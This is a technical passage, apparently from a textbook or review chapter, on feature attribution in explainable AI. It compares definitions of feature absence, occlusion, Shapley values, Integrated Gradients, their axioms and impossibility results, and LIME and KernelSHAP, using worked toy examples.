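v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_A)],

where X_A stands for the absent units' values in a random row. The *conditional* version draws only from rows that match the explained input on the present units:

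v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_A) | X_S = x_S].

Sarpong and Commey point out that the marginal and conditional versions agree in general only if the features are independent. If the features are independent and the model is also linear, filling in absent features with their column averages approximates both versions.

An invented medical model shows how much definitions of absence can differ. The data have one column for whether a patient smokes and another for whether the patient carries a lighter. Half the patients smoke, half carry a lighter, and the two columns agree for 90 per cent of patients. The model outputs 1 for smokers and 0 for everyone else, and does not use the lighter column. The patient whose output is being explained smokes and carries a lighter. The fixed baseline is a non-smoker without a lighter.

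| Present units | Fixed baseline | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Smoking | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lighter | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of smoking** | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| **Shapley value of lighter** | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The two versions give different outputs when only the lighter is present. The marginal version draws the smoking column from all patients, half of whom smoke, so the output averages 0.5, the same as with nothing present. The conditional version draws it from patients who carry a lighter, 90 per cent of whom smoke, so the output averages 0.9. Under the conditional version, adding the lighter first raises the output by 0.4 and adding it after smoking changes nothing, so the lighter's credit, averaged over the two orders, is 0.2. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*,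 work through the extreme case, in which the unused feature is an exact copy of the used one. The conditional version then gives each feature equal credit, which is 0.25 for a patient like this one.

The fixed baseline has a different weakness. It can't reveal the importance of a value that it shares with the explained input. If the reference patient were a smoker, the output would be 1 in every row and both scores would be 0, even though the model uses only smoking.

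### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal version with a causal argument. They distinguish the patient's real characteristics from the numbers typed into the program. In the world, smoking and carrying a lighter are correlated, but changing the number in the lighter column doesn't change the smoking column. The marginal version gives the expected output after setting the inputs that are present by hand, whatever the causal relations among the real characteristics. On this view, a feature that the program never reads should get a score of zero, and the conditional version is wrong when it assigns a higher one.

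The argument for the conditional version is that it uses what the known features reveal about the missing ones. Someone who knows only that a patient carries a lighter, for example, should expect a high output from this model. Covert and colleagues prove that, for a model that estimates probabilities or averages, only the conditional version gives outputs for partial inputs that obey the laws of probability under the data's real distribution. The other versions either obey those laws under an artificial distribution, such as one where all the features are independent, or don't obey them at all.

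Credit for unused features can also be useful. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on health-survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. The marginal version gave body mass index no credit, but the conditional version gave it some because it correlates with features in the model. An auditor could use this effect to check whether a model that excludes a protected characteristic relies on proxies for it, although Chen and colleagues note that a simple correlation analysis can do this too.

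Their proposal is to choose according to purpose, being "true to the model" or "true to the data". For the first purpose they used loan data. They ranked each applicant's features by score and set up to ten of them to the average, one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was close to inevitable. In a linear model, the marginal Shapley value of feature i is

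βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ),

where βᵢ is the feature's coefficient and μᵢ its mean, and the output changes by exactly this amount when the feature moves to its mean. The experiment therefore illustrates the definition of the marginal version more than it tests it.

The experiment on genes is more informative. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them, and fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal scores, because conditional scores give some credit to the dropped genes. But an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features, did about as well with marginal scores. Fitting it took seconds, compared with six hours for the conditional calculation.

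Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the decision a "catch-22". The conditional version requires a separate distribution for every set of present features, so it usually needs a second model of how the features relate, which has its own errors. Its scores also depend on which columns are in the table, even when the model's behaviour stays the same. If the medical data included a duplicate of the lighter column, then by Kumar and colleagues' formulas the score for smoking would fall from 0.30 to 0.23, and the two lighter columns would get 0.13 each, or 0.27 together before rounding.

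The marginal version has the opposite problem of ignoring how features relate, so it creates inputs that could never occur. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a table whose third column is the product of the first two. If the columns are the length, width and area of a room, the marginal version will combine a length of 5 and a width of 4 with an area of 60. The model learned nothing about such rooms, so its output for them is more or less arbitrary, but that output still affects the scores. Researchers call these inputs *off-distribution*, and a dishonest developer can exploit them. Kumar and colleagues describe an attack by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated against real people but behaved fairly on the unrealistic inputs that KernelSHAP generates, so the resulting explanations made the models look fair.

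Most users get whichever version their software computes by default. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used tool for models built from decision trees, default to the marginal version. The package shapr provides conditional estimates, but without confidence intervals that have been proven reliable. For this reason, and because conditional distributions are hard to estimate, the marginal version is a reasonable default for questions about the model itself, unless the features are so strongly related that most of the generated rows are impossible.

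Nobody has shown that one definition of absence leads to better decisions than another. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus et al., 2026) compared eight definitions using the same estimation procedure, and none was best on every numerical measure. Setting absent features to zero did best on the deletion test, but it produced different feature rankings from the definitions that draw on real data. In 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, explanations based on any of the eight definitions made decisions no more accurate than having no explanation, although they did make the reviewers more confident.

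### Hiding parts of a photograph

Image methods mostly paint over absent regions with a fixed baseline, but the paint itself can influence the prediction. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out square patches in a photo of a flatworm and gave it to ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. Depending on which patches were black, the network classified the photo as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling. Over many images, once a quarter of the picture was black, the network's new predictions were largely unrelated to what remained visible.

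The choice of fill colour also affects the explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight different fill colours and compared the top-scoring regions for each pair of colours. The explanations agreed only slightly more than random ones would.

A *vision transformer* avoids the problem because it processes an image as a set of patches, so researchers can leave patches out instead of painting over them. When Jain and colleagues removed patches, the transformer they tested usually kept its original answer or gave a related one, such as "sea slug" for the flatworm. This doesn't help researchers explain a convolutional network. Retraining the network on images with blacked-out patches reduced the bias, but the explanation then describes the retrained network rather than the original.

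Sokol and Flach examined how well different colours hide information. Their network classified a photo as an Eskimo dog with 84 per cent probability. They divided the photo into 11 superpixels and hid all but one.

| Fill for the ten hidden regions | Probability of "Eskimo dog" |
|---|---|
| None (original photo) | 84% |
| Each region's own mean colour | 78% |
| A different random colour for each region | 56% |
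| Black | 15% |

Filling the superpixels with mean colours turned the photo into a coarse mosaic that still looked like the dog. Random colours removed the shading but kept the outlines, because the superpixels followed the dog's edges. Black also removed the boundaries between neighbouring hidden regions.

They then repeated the test on photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, using the network Inception v3. They cut each photo into 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 or 40 superpixels and hid an increasing number of them, trying 100 random selections at each step. The fills included six fixed colours (black, white, red, green, blue and pink), several kinds of random colour, and the mean colour of each region. For each altered photo they recorded

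(p − p′)²,

where p is the probability of the network's top class for the original photo and p′ the probability of the same class after hiding. A small value means that the network could still recognise the object.

Mean colour was the least effective fill at every number of regions, and the gap widened as the regions became smaller. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, so filling a small region with its mean colour often barely changes it. The other fills were almost equally effective on average. Giving each region its own random colour was only negligibly less effective than using a single colour, so outlines usually matter less than the 56 per cent for the dog photo suggests.

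The evidence strongly supports Sokol and Flach's conclusion that explanations should avoid mean colour, but it doesn't show that black is a good substitute. Their measure records how much the output changed, not why. The probability of "dog" falls whether a fill removes the dog or adds a crossword puzzle, and the flatworm experiment suggests that black partly removes content and partly adds it. Colours with similar average results can also produce different explanations for a particular photo, since Jain and colleagues found that LIME's top regions changed with the colour.

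These results led Sokol and Flach to question the best-known LIME example, a classifier that tells wolves from huskies. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that the classifier relied on snow in the background. But with LIME's default fill, a hidden patch of snow becomes an off-white patch that still looks like snow. The classifier receives nearly the same input whether the patch is present or absent, so LIME can't properly measure the patch's effect.

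Sokol and Flach's objection is a valid criticism of the method, but it doesn't overturn the original finding. A fill that fails to remove snow should make the snow's score too low, and LIME highlighted the snow anyway. Ribeiro and colleagues also knew the right answer in advance, because they had chosen training photos in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not. Sokol and Flach did not repeat the experiment with another fill. Their objection matters more when nobody knows what shortcut the model uses, because a low score for a plain background may then mean only that the fill matched it.

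### Painting in a plausible background

*Inpainting* uses a generative model to fill a hidden region with content that fits the rest of the picture. Covert and colleagues say it approximates the conditional version, because the fill depends on what remains visible. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) applied inpainting to ecological images, where an explanation has to show experts variations that could occur in nature.

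Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, used an inpainting model called LaMa to fill the regions that LIME removes, and left the rest of LIME unchanged. One of their test images contained a sticking plaster, which the network had labelled correctly. LIME ranked the plaster first when it used LaMa, but not with any of eight simple fills, including black and various mean and median colours.

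To measure realism, Lindl and colleagues compared 10,000 real photos with 50,000 altered ones using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far apart two sets of images are in the activations they produce in a late layer of a network. Lower values mean more realistic images. LaMa scored 6.7 and LIME's mean colour scored 30.5. An older inpainting model, DeepFill, scored 56.5, so inpainting can produce less realistic images than plain colour. These scores are especially relevant because the activations came from Inception v3, the same network whose predictions they explained.

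The gain in the quality of the explanations was smaller. For each of 100 photos, Lindl and colleagues cropped the smallest rectangle that contained the high-scoring regions, enlarged it and ran the network on it. Their score is

log(a) − log(p),

where a is the rectangle's share of the image (counted as at least 5 per cent) and p the probability of the original class. Lower is better, since a good explanation finds a small area that is enough for recognition. The average fell from −1.625 with ordinary LIME to −1.816 with LaMa in its best setting, which makes the ratio of area to probability about 17 per cent smaller. In the worst of four settings the reduction was only about 6 per cent, and the researchers compared the settings on the same 100 photos. The size of the benefit on new images is therefore uncertain. An explanation also took about 12 seconds instead of 4.

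Inpainting makes the scores depend on a second model. In one photo, the hidden region covered three rose hips but left thin traces of their edges, and the inpainting model, LaMa, used them to paint the rose hips back in. Lindl and colleagues solved this by widening the hidden region by 8 pixels on each side, but the best average score came from widening it by 3 pixels. A wider margin also cuts into neighbouring regions, so hiding one unit removes part of the units next to it.

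Inpainting also fills a region differently depending on what else is hidden, whereas an ordinary colour fill looks the same every time. For example, inpainting may restore half of a dog's face when the other half is visible but not when both halves are hidden. Lindl and colleagues suggest this is one reason their rankings were slightly less stable than those of ordinary LIME. Over ten runs, agreement among the rankings was 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.89 for ordinary LIME.

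The conditional version requires filling a region with what its surroundings imply, so restoring the rose hips was not exactly a mistake. But it would make the region seem unimportant even if the network relied on it. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) recommends inpainting as a way to remove information, but warns that the choice of inpainting model also has important consequences. Realism alone would not solve the problem with the wolves, either, because a good inpainting model will fill a hidden patch of a snowy field with more snow. To test whether a classifier relies on the snow, someone would have to hide all of it at once and check that the new background contains none.

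## Dividing an output among units

The scoring step turns the value function v into one number per unit. Three common rules for doing this are occlusion, the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients. With the same model and the same way of deleting words, occlusion gives the word "good" in "not good film" a score of −1, and the other two rules give it +1.

### Three rules on one phrase

*Occlusion* removes one unit from the full input and records how much the output changes. If N is the set of all m units, the score of unit i is

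φᵢ = v(N) − v(N∖{i}).

The full phrase has an output of −2. Deleting "not" leaves "good film", with an output of 3, so "not" scores −2 − 3 = −5. Deleting "good" leaves "not film", with an output of −1, so "good" scores −2 − (−1) = −1. "Film" scores 0. Occlusion needs only one run of the model per unit and one for the full input. But the scores add up to −6, while the output is −2, because occlusion counts the −4ng term in the model's formula, −n + 3g − 4ng, twice. Deleting either word removes that term, so both words' scores include the full −4.

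The *Shapley value* starts from the empty input and adds the units one at a time. It records how much the output changes when unit i arrives, and averages this change over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of units in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which the units in S, and no others, come before i. With three words, it is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each S with one word and 1/3 when S contains both other words. "Good" adds 3 to the output if it comes before "not" and subtracts 1 if it comes after. Each case covers half of the orders, so "good" scores ½ × 3 + ½ × (−1) = 1. "Not" changes the output by −1 if it comes before "good" and by −5 if it comes after, so it scores −3.

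An exact calculation needs the output for all 2ᵐ sets, so most software estimates the average, either from a random sample of orders or with KernelSHAP's regression. For tree models, TreeSHAP computes the average exactly in a reasonable time.

*Integrated Gradients*, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, uses the model's gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each input number changes. The gradient at the explained input can mislead by itself. Suppose a function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and is flat from there on. At x = 2 its gradient is 0, although x is the only reason the output isn't 0. Integrated Gradients avoids this by moving in a straight line from the baseline r to the input x and adding up the gradient along the way:

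φᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (r + α(x − r)) dα.

Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough in practice.

To apply this to the phrase, we let n and g in the model's formula take any value between 0 and 1. On the line from the baseline to the full phrase, both equal α. The gradient for "not" is −1 − 4g, which equals −1 − 4α on the line and averages −3. The gradient for "good" is 3 − 4n, which equals 3 − 4α on the line and averages 1.

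| Rule | "not" | "good" | "film" | Sum | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | −5 | −1 | 0 | −6 | What does the word contribute, given that all the others are present? |
| Shapley value | −3 | 1 | 0 | −2 | What does the word contribute on average if the words arrive in random order? |
| Integrated Gradients | −3 | 1 | 0 | −2 | What does the word contribute if all the words fade in together? |

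The score for "good" changes sign because the word's effect depends on "not". Occlusion measures the effect only when "not" is fully present, where it is −1. The other two rules also include cases where "not" is absent or only partly present, in which "good" helps. None of the scores is wrong, but a reader who mistakes +1 for the occlusion score will expect deleting "good" to lower the rating, when it actually raises it from −2 to −1.

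The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients don't always agree, because Integrated Gradients depends on how the model behaves at inputs between 0 and 1, and no text corresponds to half of "not". In a real language model, the path runs through embeddings that belong to no word. If the last term of the formula were −4n²g, all eight phrases would keep their outputs, so the occlusion scores and Shapley values would stay the same. But Integrated Gradients would give about −3.67 to "not" and 1.67 to "good".

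In another example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the output is the smaller of two inputs. With a baseline of 0 for both and inputs of 1 and 3, the output is 1. Integrated Gradients gives the first input all the credit, because it is the smaller one all along the line from the baseline to the inputs. The Shapley value gives each input ½, because raising only one of them from 0 leaves the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

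### The axioms and what they settle

It is hard to choose between such answers by experiment. If removing high-scoring pixels barely changes a prediction, the scores may be bad, or the model may be behaving oddly on a damaged picture. Sundararajan and colleagues found no test that could separate these explanations, so they chose their method by its mathematical properties, or *axioms*. Four axioms appear in most of this work.

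| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution completeness | The scores add up to the output minus the baseline output | φ₁ + … + φₘ = v(N) − v(∅) |
| Symmetry | Two units that always have the same effect get the same score | If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S without i and j, then φᵢ = φⱼ |
| Dummy | A unit that never changes the output scores 0 | If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S without i, then φᵢ = 0 |
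| Linearity | The scores of a weighted sum of two value functions are the weighted sums of their scores | φᵢ(av + bw) = aφᵢ(v) + bφᵢ(w) |

Completeness makes the size of a score meaningful, which matters when people use the output as a quantity, such as an insurance premium. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) points out that linearity suits models that average the votes of several smaller models, because the scores for the combined model are then the averages of the scores for the smaller models.

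The Shapley value satisfies all four axioms. Integrated Gradients satisfies versions of them stated in terms of f instead of v. Under its dummy axiom, for example, an input scores 0 if f doesn't depend on it. Occlusion satisfies symmetry, dummy and linearity but not completeness, as the sum of −6 shows.

The dummy axiom applies to v, so the lighter's conditional score of 0.2 in the smoking example doesn't violate it. Learning that a patient carries a lighter changes v even though f never uses that information.

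For a fixed value function, the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. Sarpong and Commey outline the proof, which goes back to Lloyd Shapley's 1953 work on games. The proof starts with value functions that equal 1 when every unit in some group T is present, and 0 otherwise. Units outside T never change the output, so they score 0 by the dummy axiom. Units inside T are interchangeable, so they have equal scores by symmetry. These scores add up to 1 by completeness, so each is 1 divided by the number of units in T. Any value function that is 0 for the empty set can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of such functions, and linearity then determines all its scores.

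The running example's formula is already a sum of this kind. The group containing only "not" has weight −1, the group containing only "good" has weight 3, and the pair has weight −4. Splitting the −4 equally between the two words gives −1 − 2 = −3 for "not" and 3 − 2 = 1 for "good".

Lundberg and Lee derive the same values from a different set of properties, including *consistency*, which requires that a unit's score not fall if the model changes so that the unit's contribution grows or stays the same whatever else is present. Their theorem applies "for a given simplified input mapping", so the units and the mapping back to the input are already fixed. The axioms can't be used to judge those choices. With "good film" as the baseline, the Shapley values are −5 for "not" and 0 for "good", because "good" no longer differs from the baseline. With "not good" as a single unit and an empty baseline,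 that unit scores −2. In the smoking example, the score for smoking was 1, 0.5 or 0.3, depending on how absence was defined. All these scores are Shapley values and satisfy all four axioms, so even a score called "the unique fair attribution" depends on the choice of units and the definition of absence, which often affect it most.

The corresponding claim for Integrated Gradients needed extra axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues stated that only *path methods*, which add up gradients along some path from the baseline to the input, satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and a further axiom that two networks computing the same function get the same scores. They then argued that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. Other researchers found counterexamples to both steps. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) explain in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients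 Attribution Method* that the first step works with an added axiom: if moving any input towards its value in the example being explained never lowers the output, no score may be negative. Even then, the axioms also allow averages over several paths, such as the Shapley value, which averages over m! paths that each switch the inputs on one at a time. Still more axioms are needed to single out Integrated Gradients, such as one requiring that scores stay the same when an input is rescaled, say from metres to feet.

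Nothing about a model requires interactions to be split equally, and *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) criticises the equal split for ignoring how the inputs move between the starting point and the explained input. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that methods obeying the usual axioms tend to produce similar scores, so agreement between such methods is only weak evidence for their scores. The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients, for example, both give −3 and 1 because both split the −4 interaction in half.

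### Scoring interactions separately

An explanation can also report the −4 as a separate item. The *interaction* between units i and j is the effect of adding both, minus the effects of adding each alone:

v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅).

For "not" and "good" this is −2 − (−1) − 3 + 0 = −4. The explanation then has three parts: "not" lowers the rating by 1, "good" raises it by 3, and the two together lower it by a further 4. These still add up to −2, and for this model a reader can work out every row of the table from them, but not from −3 and 1.

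A feature that affects the output can still get a score of 0. Suppose "good" were worth 2 instead of 3, so that the formula was −n + 2g − 4ng. Adding "good" would then raise the output by 2 without "not" and lower it by 2 with "not". Its score would be the average, 0, the same as for "film", which never changes the output. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives examples of models in which a feature relevant to the prediction has a Shapley value of 0.

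When there are more than two units, the interaction between a pair can depend on which others are present, so a scoring rule has to average again. Sarpong and Commey describe two such rules. The Shapley–Taylor index extends the Shapley value to groups of units up to a chosen size. With a maximum size of two, it gives the scores of −1, 3 and −4 above. Integrated Hessians applies Integrated Gradients twice and produces a square table of scores, with one entry for each ordered pair of units and one for each unit paired with itself.

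| | "not" | "good" |
|---|---|---|
| "not" | −2 | −1 |
| "good" | −1 | 2 |

The four entries add up to −2, and each row adds up to the word's Integrated Gradients score. But the entries for the pair add up to only −2, because the method assigns the other half of the −4 to the words' own entries. So even an interaction score should be reported with the rule that produced it. The list of interactions can also get long, since 50 units form 1,225 pairs. A practical compromise is to report interactions only for the few units with the highest single scores, but this would miss a word like "good" in the last example, whose score is 0.

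### What a score can't show about changing the input

Two models with identical scores can respond in opposite ways to the same change. One such pair is the running example and a second invented model, −3n + g, which has no interaction.

| Text | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| film | 0 | 0 |
| not film | −1 | −3 |
| good film | 3 | 1 |
| not good film | −2 | −2 |

For the input "not good film", "not" has a Shapley value of −3 in both models and "good" has a value of 1. Deleting "good" raises the first model's output but lowers the second's, so a reader can't predict the effect of the deletion from the scores alone.

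Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem affects every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. (They use a narrower form of linearity: if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.) The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output behaves as one feature changes within a small interval around its current value, such as a loan applicant who wants to know whether a slightly higher income would help.

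The theorem requires that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline includes values outside the small interval. The set of models under consideration must also include models that behave in any way the user wants to test inside the interval and follow simple piecewise linear functions outside it. Moderately sized neural networks meet this last condition, but linear models don't, so for linear models the user can infer the behaviour from the scores.

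Suppose the user has to decide between two behaviours, such as "rising" and "falling", from the scores alone. *Specificity* is the probability of answering correctly when the model is rising, and *sensitivity* is the same probability when it is falling, each taken for the worst possible model of its kind. The theorem states that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

A coin flip already achieves ½ + ½ = 1, so no way of reading the scores can guarantee better results than guessing.

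Income alone is enough to illustrate the proof. Take a baseline income of 0 and an applicant who earns 50,000. One model's output rises steadily from 0 to 0.5 at 50,000 and keeps rising. Another model's output rises from 0 to 0.7 at 40,000, then falls, passing through 0.5 at 50,000. Completeness gives income a score of 0.5 in both cases, but a raise would increase the first model's output and decrease the second's. Adding other features doesn't remove the problem, because linearity gives income the same score in a larger model whose output doesn't depend on them. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near the applicant and any score, some model has both.

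The theorem limits the conclusions that people can draw from the scores of the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients, which both satisfy completeness and linearity. Some later summaries get this wrong. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes the theorem as a proof that these two properties can't coexist, and Sarpong and Commey describe it as a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

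The result is also a worst case, so it leaves open whether scores mislead on ordinary models. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a family of very simple one-feature models with randomly drawn coefficients, the sign of the score disagrees with the direction of the slope between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of five tables of data and three image collections. For 20 examples per network, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and recorded the output. They then tested how well the scores predicted whether raising the feature was better than lowering it and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

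SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, three methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input (the plain gradient, an averaged gradient called SmoothGrad, and LIME) sometimes did much better. This is good evidence against using SHAP or Integrated Gradients for these questions, since other methods could sometimes answer them. The image results are weaker evidence because every method was close to guessing and the features were single pixels, which few explanations for people would use as units.

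Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that made this mistake. It treated Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's measure of patient survival. A zero can also come from large effects that cancel out, as the version of "good" worth 2 shows.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest stating the question precisely and then running the model on inputs that answer it. Someone who wants to know what happens without "good" can delete the word and look at the output. Occlusion does exactly this, and because it isn't complete, the theorem doesn't apply to it. For the question of whether a feature matters at all within an interval, they propose running the model at n random points in the interval and checking whether the output changes enough at any of them. This never raises a false alarm. If the output can't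 change faster than L times the change in the feature, the probability of detecting an effect of at least ε within a distance δ is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

Five runs give a probability of 92 per cent when L = 1, the feature changes by 5 per cent and the effect on the output is 1 per cent. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, so the same guarantee takes roughly 20,000 runs for a watermark of ten pixels. Direct queries therefore work well for one specific question, but scores can still provide the initial list of units worth asking about, which direct queries don't replace.

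Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) extend the negative result to other kinds of explanation in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They start with the models that a user considers possible and that give the observed prediction. They call an explanation *informative* if learning it narrows these models to a less complex set, with complexity measured by how well the models in a set can fit random labels. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, but informative if the tree is known to be shallow. Plain gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general. Local methods may have done better in the experiments on tables because the networks trained on the tables were quite simple, as Bilodeau and colleagues suspect.

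An explanation can also become informative if its provider adds facts about the model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, propose reporting a region around the explained input in which the scores stay nearly the same. Readers can still misinterpret the scores within that region. In the paper's example, a model predicts heart disease, and the SHAP values for age rise with age among similar patients. A doctor would conclude that the model predicts a higher risk for an older patient. But for the patient whose prediction is being explained, raising age alone lowers the predicted risk, because the scores of other features can also change with age.

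The doctor's reading is valid only if the model is *additive*, meaning that it is a sum of separate functions of each feature, with no interactions. Günther and colleagues prove an approximate version for a limited region. If there are d features, and each one's score has an average variance of at most ε among patients who share the same value of that feature, then some additive model matches the original in that region with a mean squared error of at most d²ε. Their card also checks whether the reading holds by querying the model directly. It takes the patient's 50 nearest neighbours, varies the age of each one, runs the model on these altered patients, and draws the largest and smallest changes in the prediction as a band around the SHAP values. The plot can stand in for the effect of age only if the band is narrow.

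Rankings have a separate weakness that no scoring rule can remove. Caraker and colleagues consider two strongly correlated features, such as income and the ratio of debt to income. Two models of the same kind, trained with different random seeds, can each rely mainly on a different one of these features. A ranking faithful to each model must then change with the seed. Keeping the ranking stable requires tying the two features, so it no longer puts every feature in order. Caraker and colleagues found such instability in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets, and recommend averaging the scores of at least 25 retrained models. However, the average describes the training procedure rather than the single model that made a decision.

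## Fitting a simple model over the units

Surrogate methods fit a simple formula to many of the model's outputs and use its coefficients as scores. The coefficients depend on which altered inputs go into the fit and how much weight each one gets. For "not good film", these choices alone can determine whether "good" gets a positive or negative score.

### The LIME procedure

Ribeiro and colleagues define LIME's explanation of an input x as the simple model g that minimises

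L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g).

L measures how badly g imitates f near x. Ω is a penalty for complexity, such as the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero coefficients in a linear formula. For linear formulas, they use

L = Σ πₓ(z) · [f(hₓ(z)) − g(z)]², with πₓ(z) = exp(−D²/σ²).

The sum runs over the sampled patterns z of present and absent units. D is the distance between the altered input and the original, and the width σ controls how quickly the weight πₓ falls as that distance grows. The procedure has five steps:

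1. Turn x into m units, all of them present.
2. Pick at random how many units to keep, then which ones. Repeat this N times.
3. Map each pattern back to an ordinary input and run the model on it.
4. Give each result its weight πₓ.
5. Select at most K units with the lasso, then fit their coefficients by weighted least squares.

The limit K serves as the penalty Ω, which is zero for up to K units and infinite beyond that. With K = 1, the explanation of "not good film" would list only "not". Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 samples to explain a model made of 1,000 decision trees, which took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes, because the network has to run on each sample.

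The user has to choose the units, the mapping back, N, the distance, σ, K and the kind of simple model. In *bLIMEy*, Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) group these choices into three interchangeable modules (representation, sampling and explanation) and warn that a choice in one can undermine another. For example, if the model gives nearly the same output for every sampled input, the surrogate has almost no variation to fit. If the user turns off binning for a table, LIME draws new values using each column's spread over the whole dataset, so many samples land far from the row being explained.

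### How closeness changes the sign of a score

In the running example, the model's output is −n + 3g − 4ng, where n and g are 1 if "not" and "good" are present and 0 otherwise. If D² is the number of missing words, each missing word multiplies a pattern's weight by w = exp(−1/σ²). The full phrase has weight 1, a phrase missing one word has weight w, and a phrase missing two has weight w². There are only eight patterns, so the fit can use each one once, without random sampling.

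These weights have the same effect as keeping each word independently with probability p = 1/(1 + w). The coefficient of "good" is then its average effect. "Good" adds 3 when "not" is absent and subtracts 1 when "not" is present, so its coefficient is 3(1 − p) − p = 3 − 4p. By the same reasoning, the coefficient of "not" is −1 − 4p. The intercept, the formula's prediction with no words present, is 4p², and the coefficient of "film" is 0.

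| w | p | Intercept | "not" | "good" | Prediction for "not good film" | Weighted R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | −3 | 1 | −1 | 0.71 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 1.78 | −3.67 | 0.33 | −1.56 | 0.79 |
| 1/4 | 4/5 | 2.56 | −4.2 | −0.2 | −1.84 | 0.87 |

The score for "good" changes sign at w = 1/3. It is slightly positive at a width σ of 1 and slightly negative at 0.9, although the model, the words and the outputs are the same. As w approaches 0, the scores approach the occlusion scores of −5 and −1. Widening the fit therefore changes what the score measures, from the effect of removing a single word to the word's effect across many versions of the phrase.

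The surrogate also gets the explained phrase wrong. With w = 1, it predicts −1, but the model outputs −2. A narrower fit reduces this error but increases it for phrases further away. With w = 1/4, the surrogate predicts 2.56 for "film" alone, but the model outputs 0.

Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting how well the surrogate fits the sampled outputs. This is worth doing, but it can't show which width to choose, because R² rises down the table partly as a result of the narrower fits giving less weight to the phrases they get wrong. Machine learning practitioners ordinarily test a fitted model on data it has not seen, but Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) write in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that they know of no LIME software that does this. With few samples and many units, the surrogate may fit the samples closely and still predict new patterns badly.

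### Weights that produce Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee chose the weights by working backwards from the properties they wanted the scores to have. Their method, KernelSHAP, sets Ω to zero and gives a pattern with k of m units present the weight

(m − 1) / [C(m, k) · k · (m − k)],

where C(m, k) is the number of patterns with exactly k units present. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or m, so the formula has to match the model exactly on the empty input and the full one. In practice, the software treats these two matches as constraints and solves for the remaining coefficients.

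With three words, each of the other six patterns has the same weight, 1/3. The empty phrase has an output of 0, so the intercept must be 0. The full phrase has an output of −2, so the three scores must add up to −2. Among all scores that meet these conditions, the Shapley values (−3 for "not", 1 for "good" and 0 for "film") give the smallest squared error on the remaining phrases.

LIME with w = 1 gave the same three scores, but only because this model has no interactions among more than two words. Suppose another model outputs 12 when three particular words are all present, and 0 otherwise. The Shapley value of each word is 4. LIME with w = 1 gives each word a score of 3 and an intercept of −3, so it predicts 6 for the full phrase instead of 12. Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's usual weights, chosen by rule of thumb, can produce scores that violate completeness, consistency or both.

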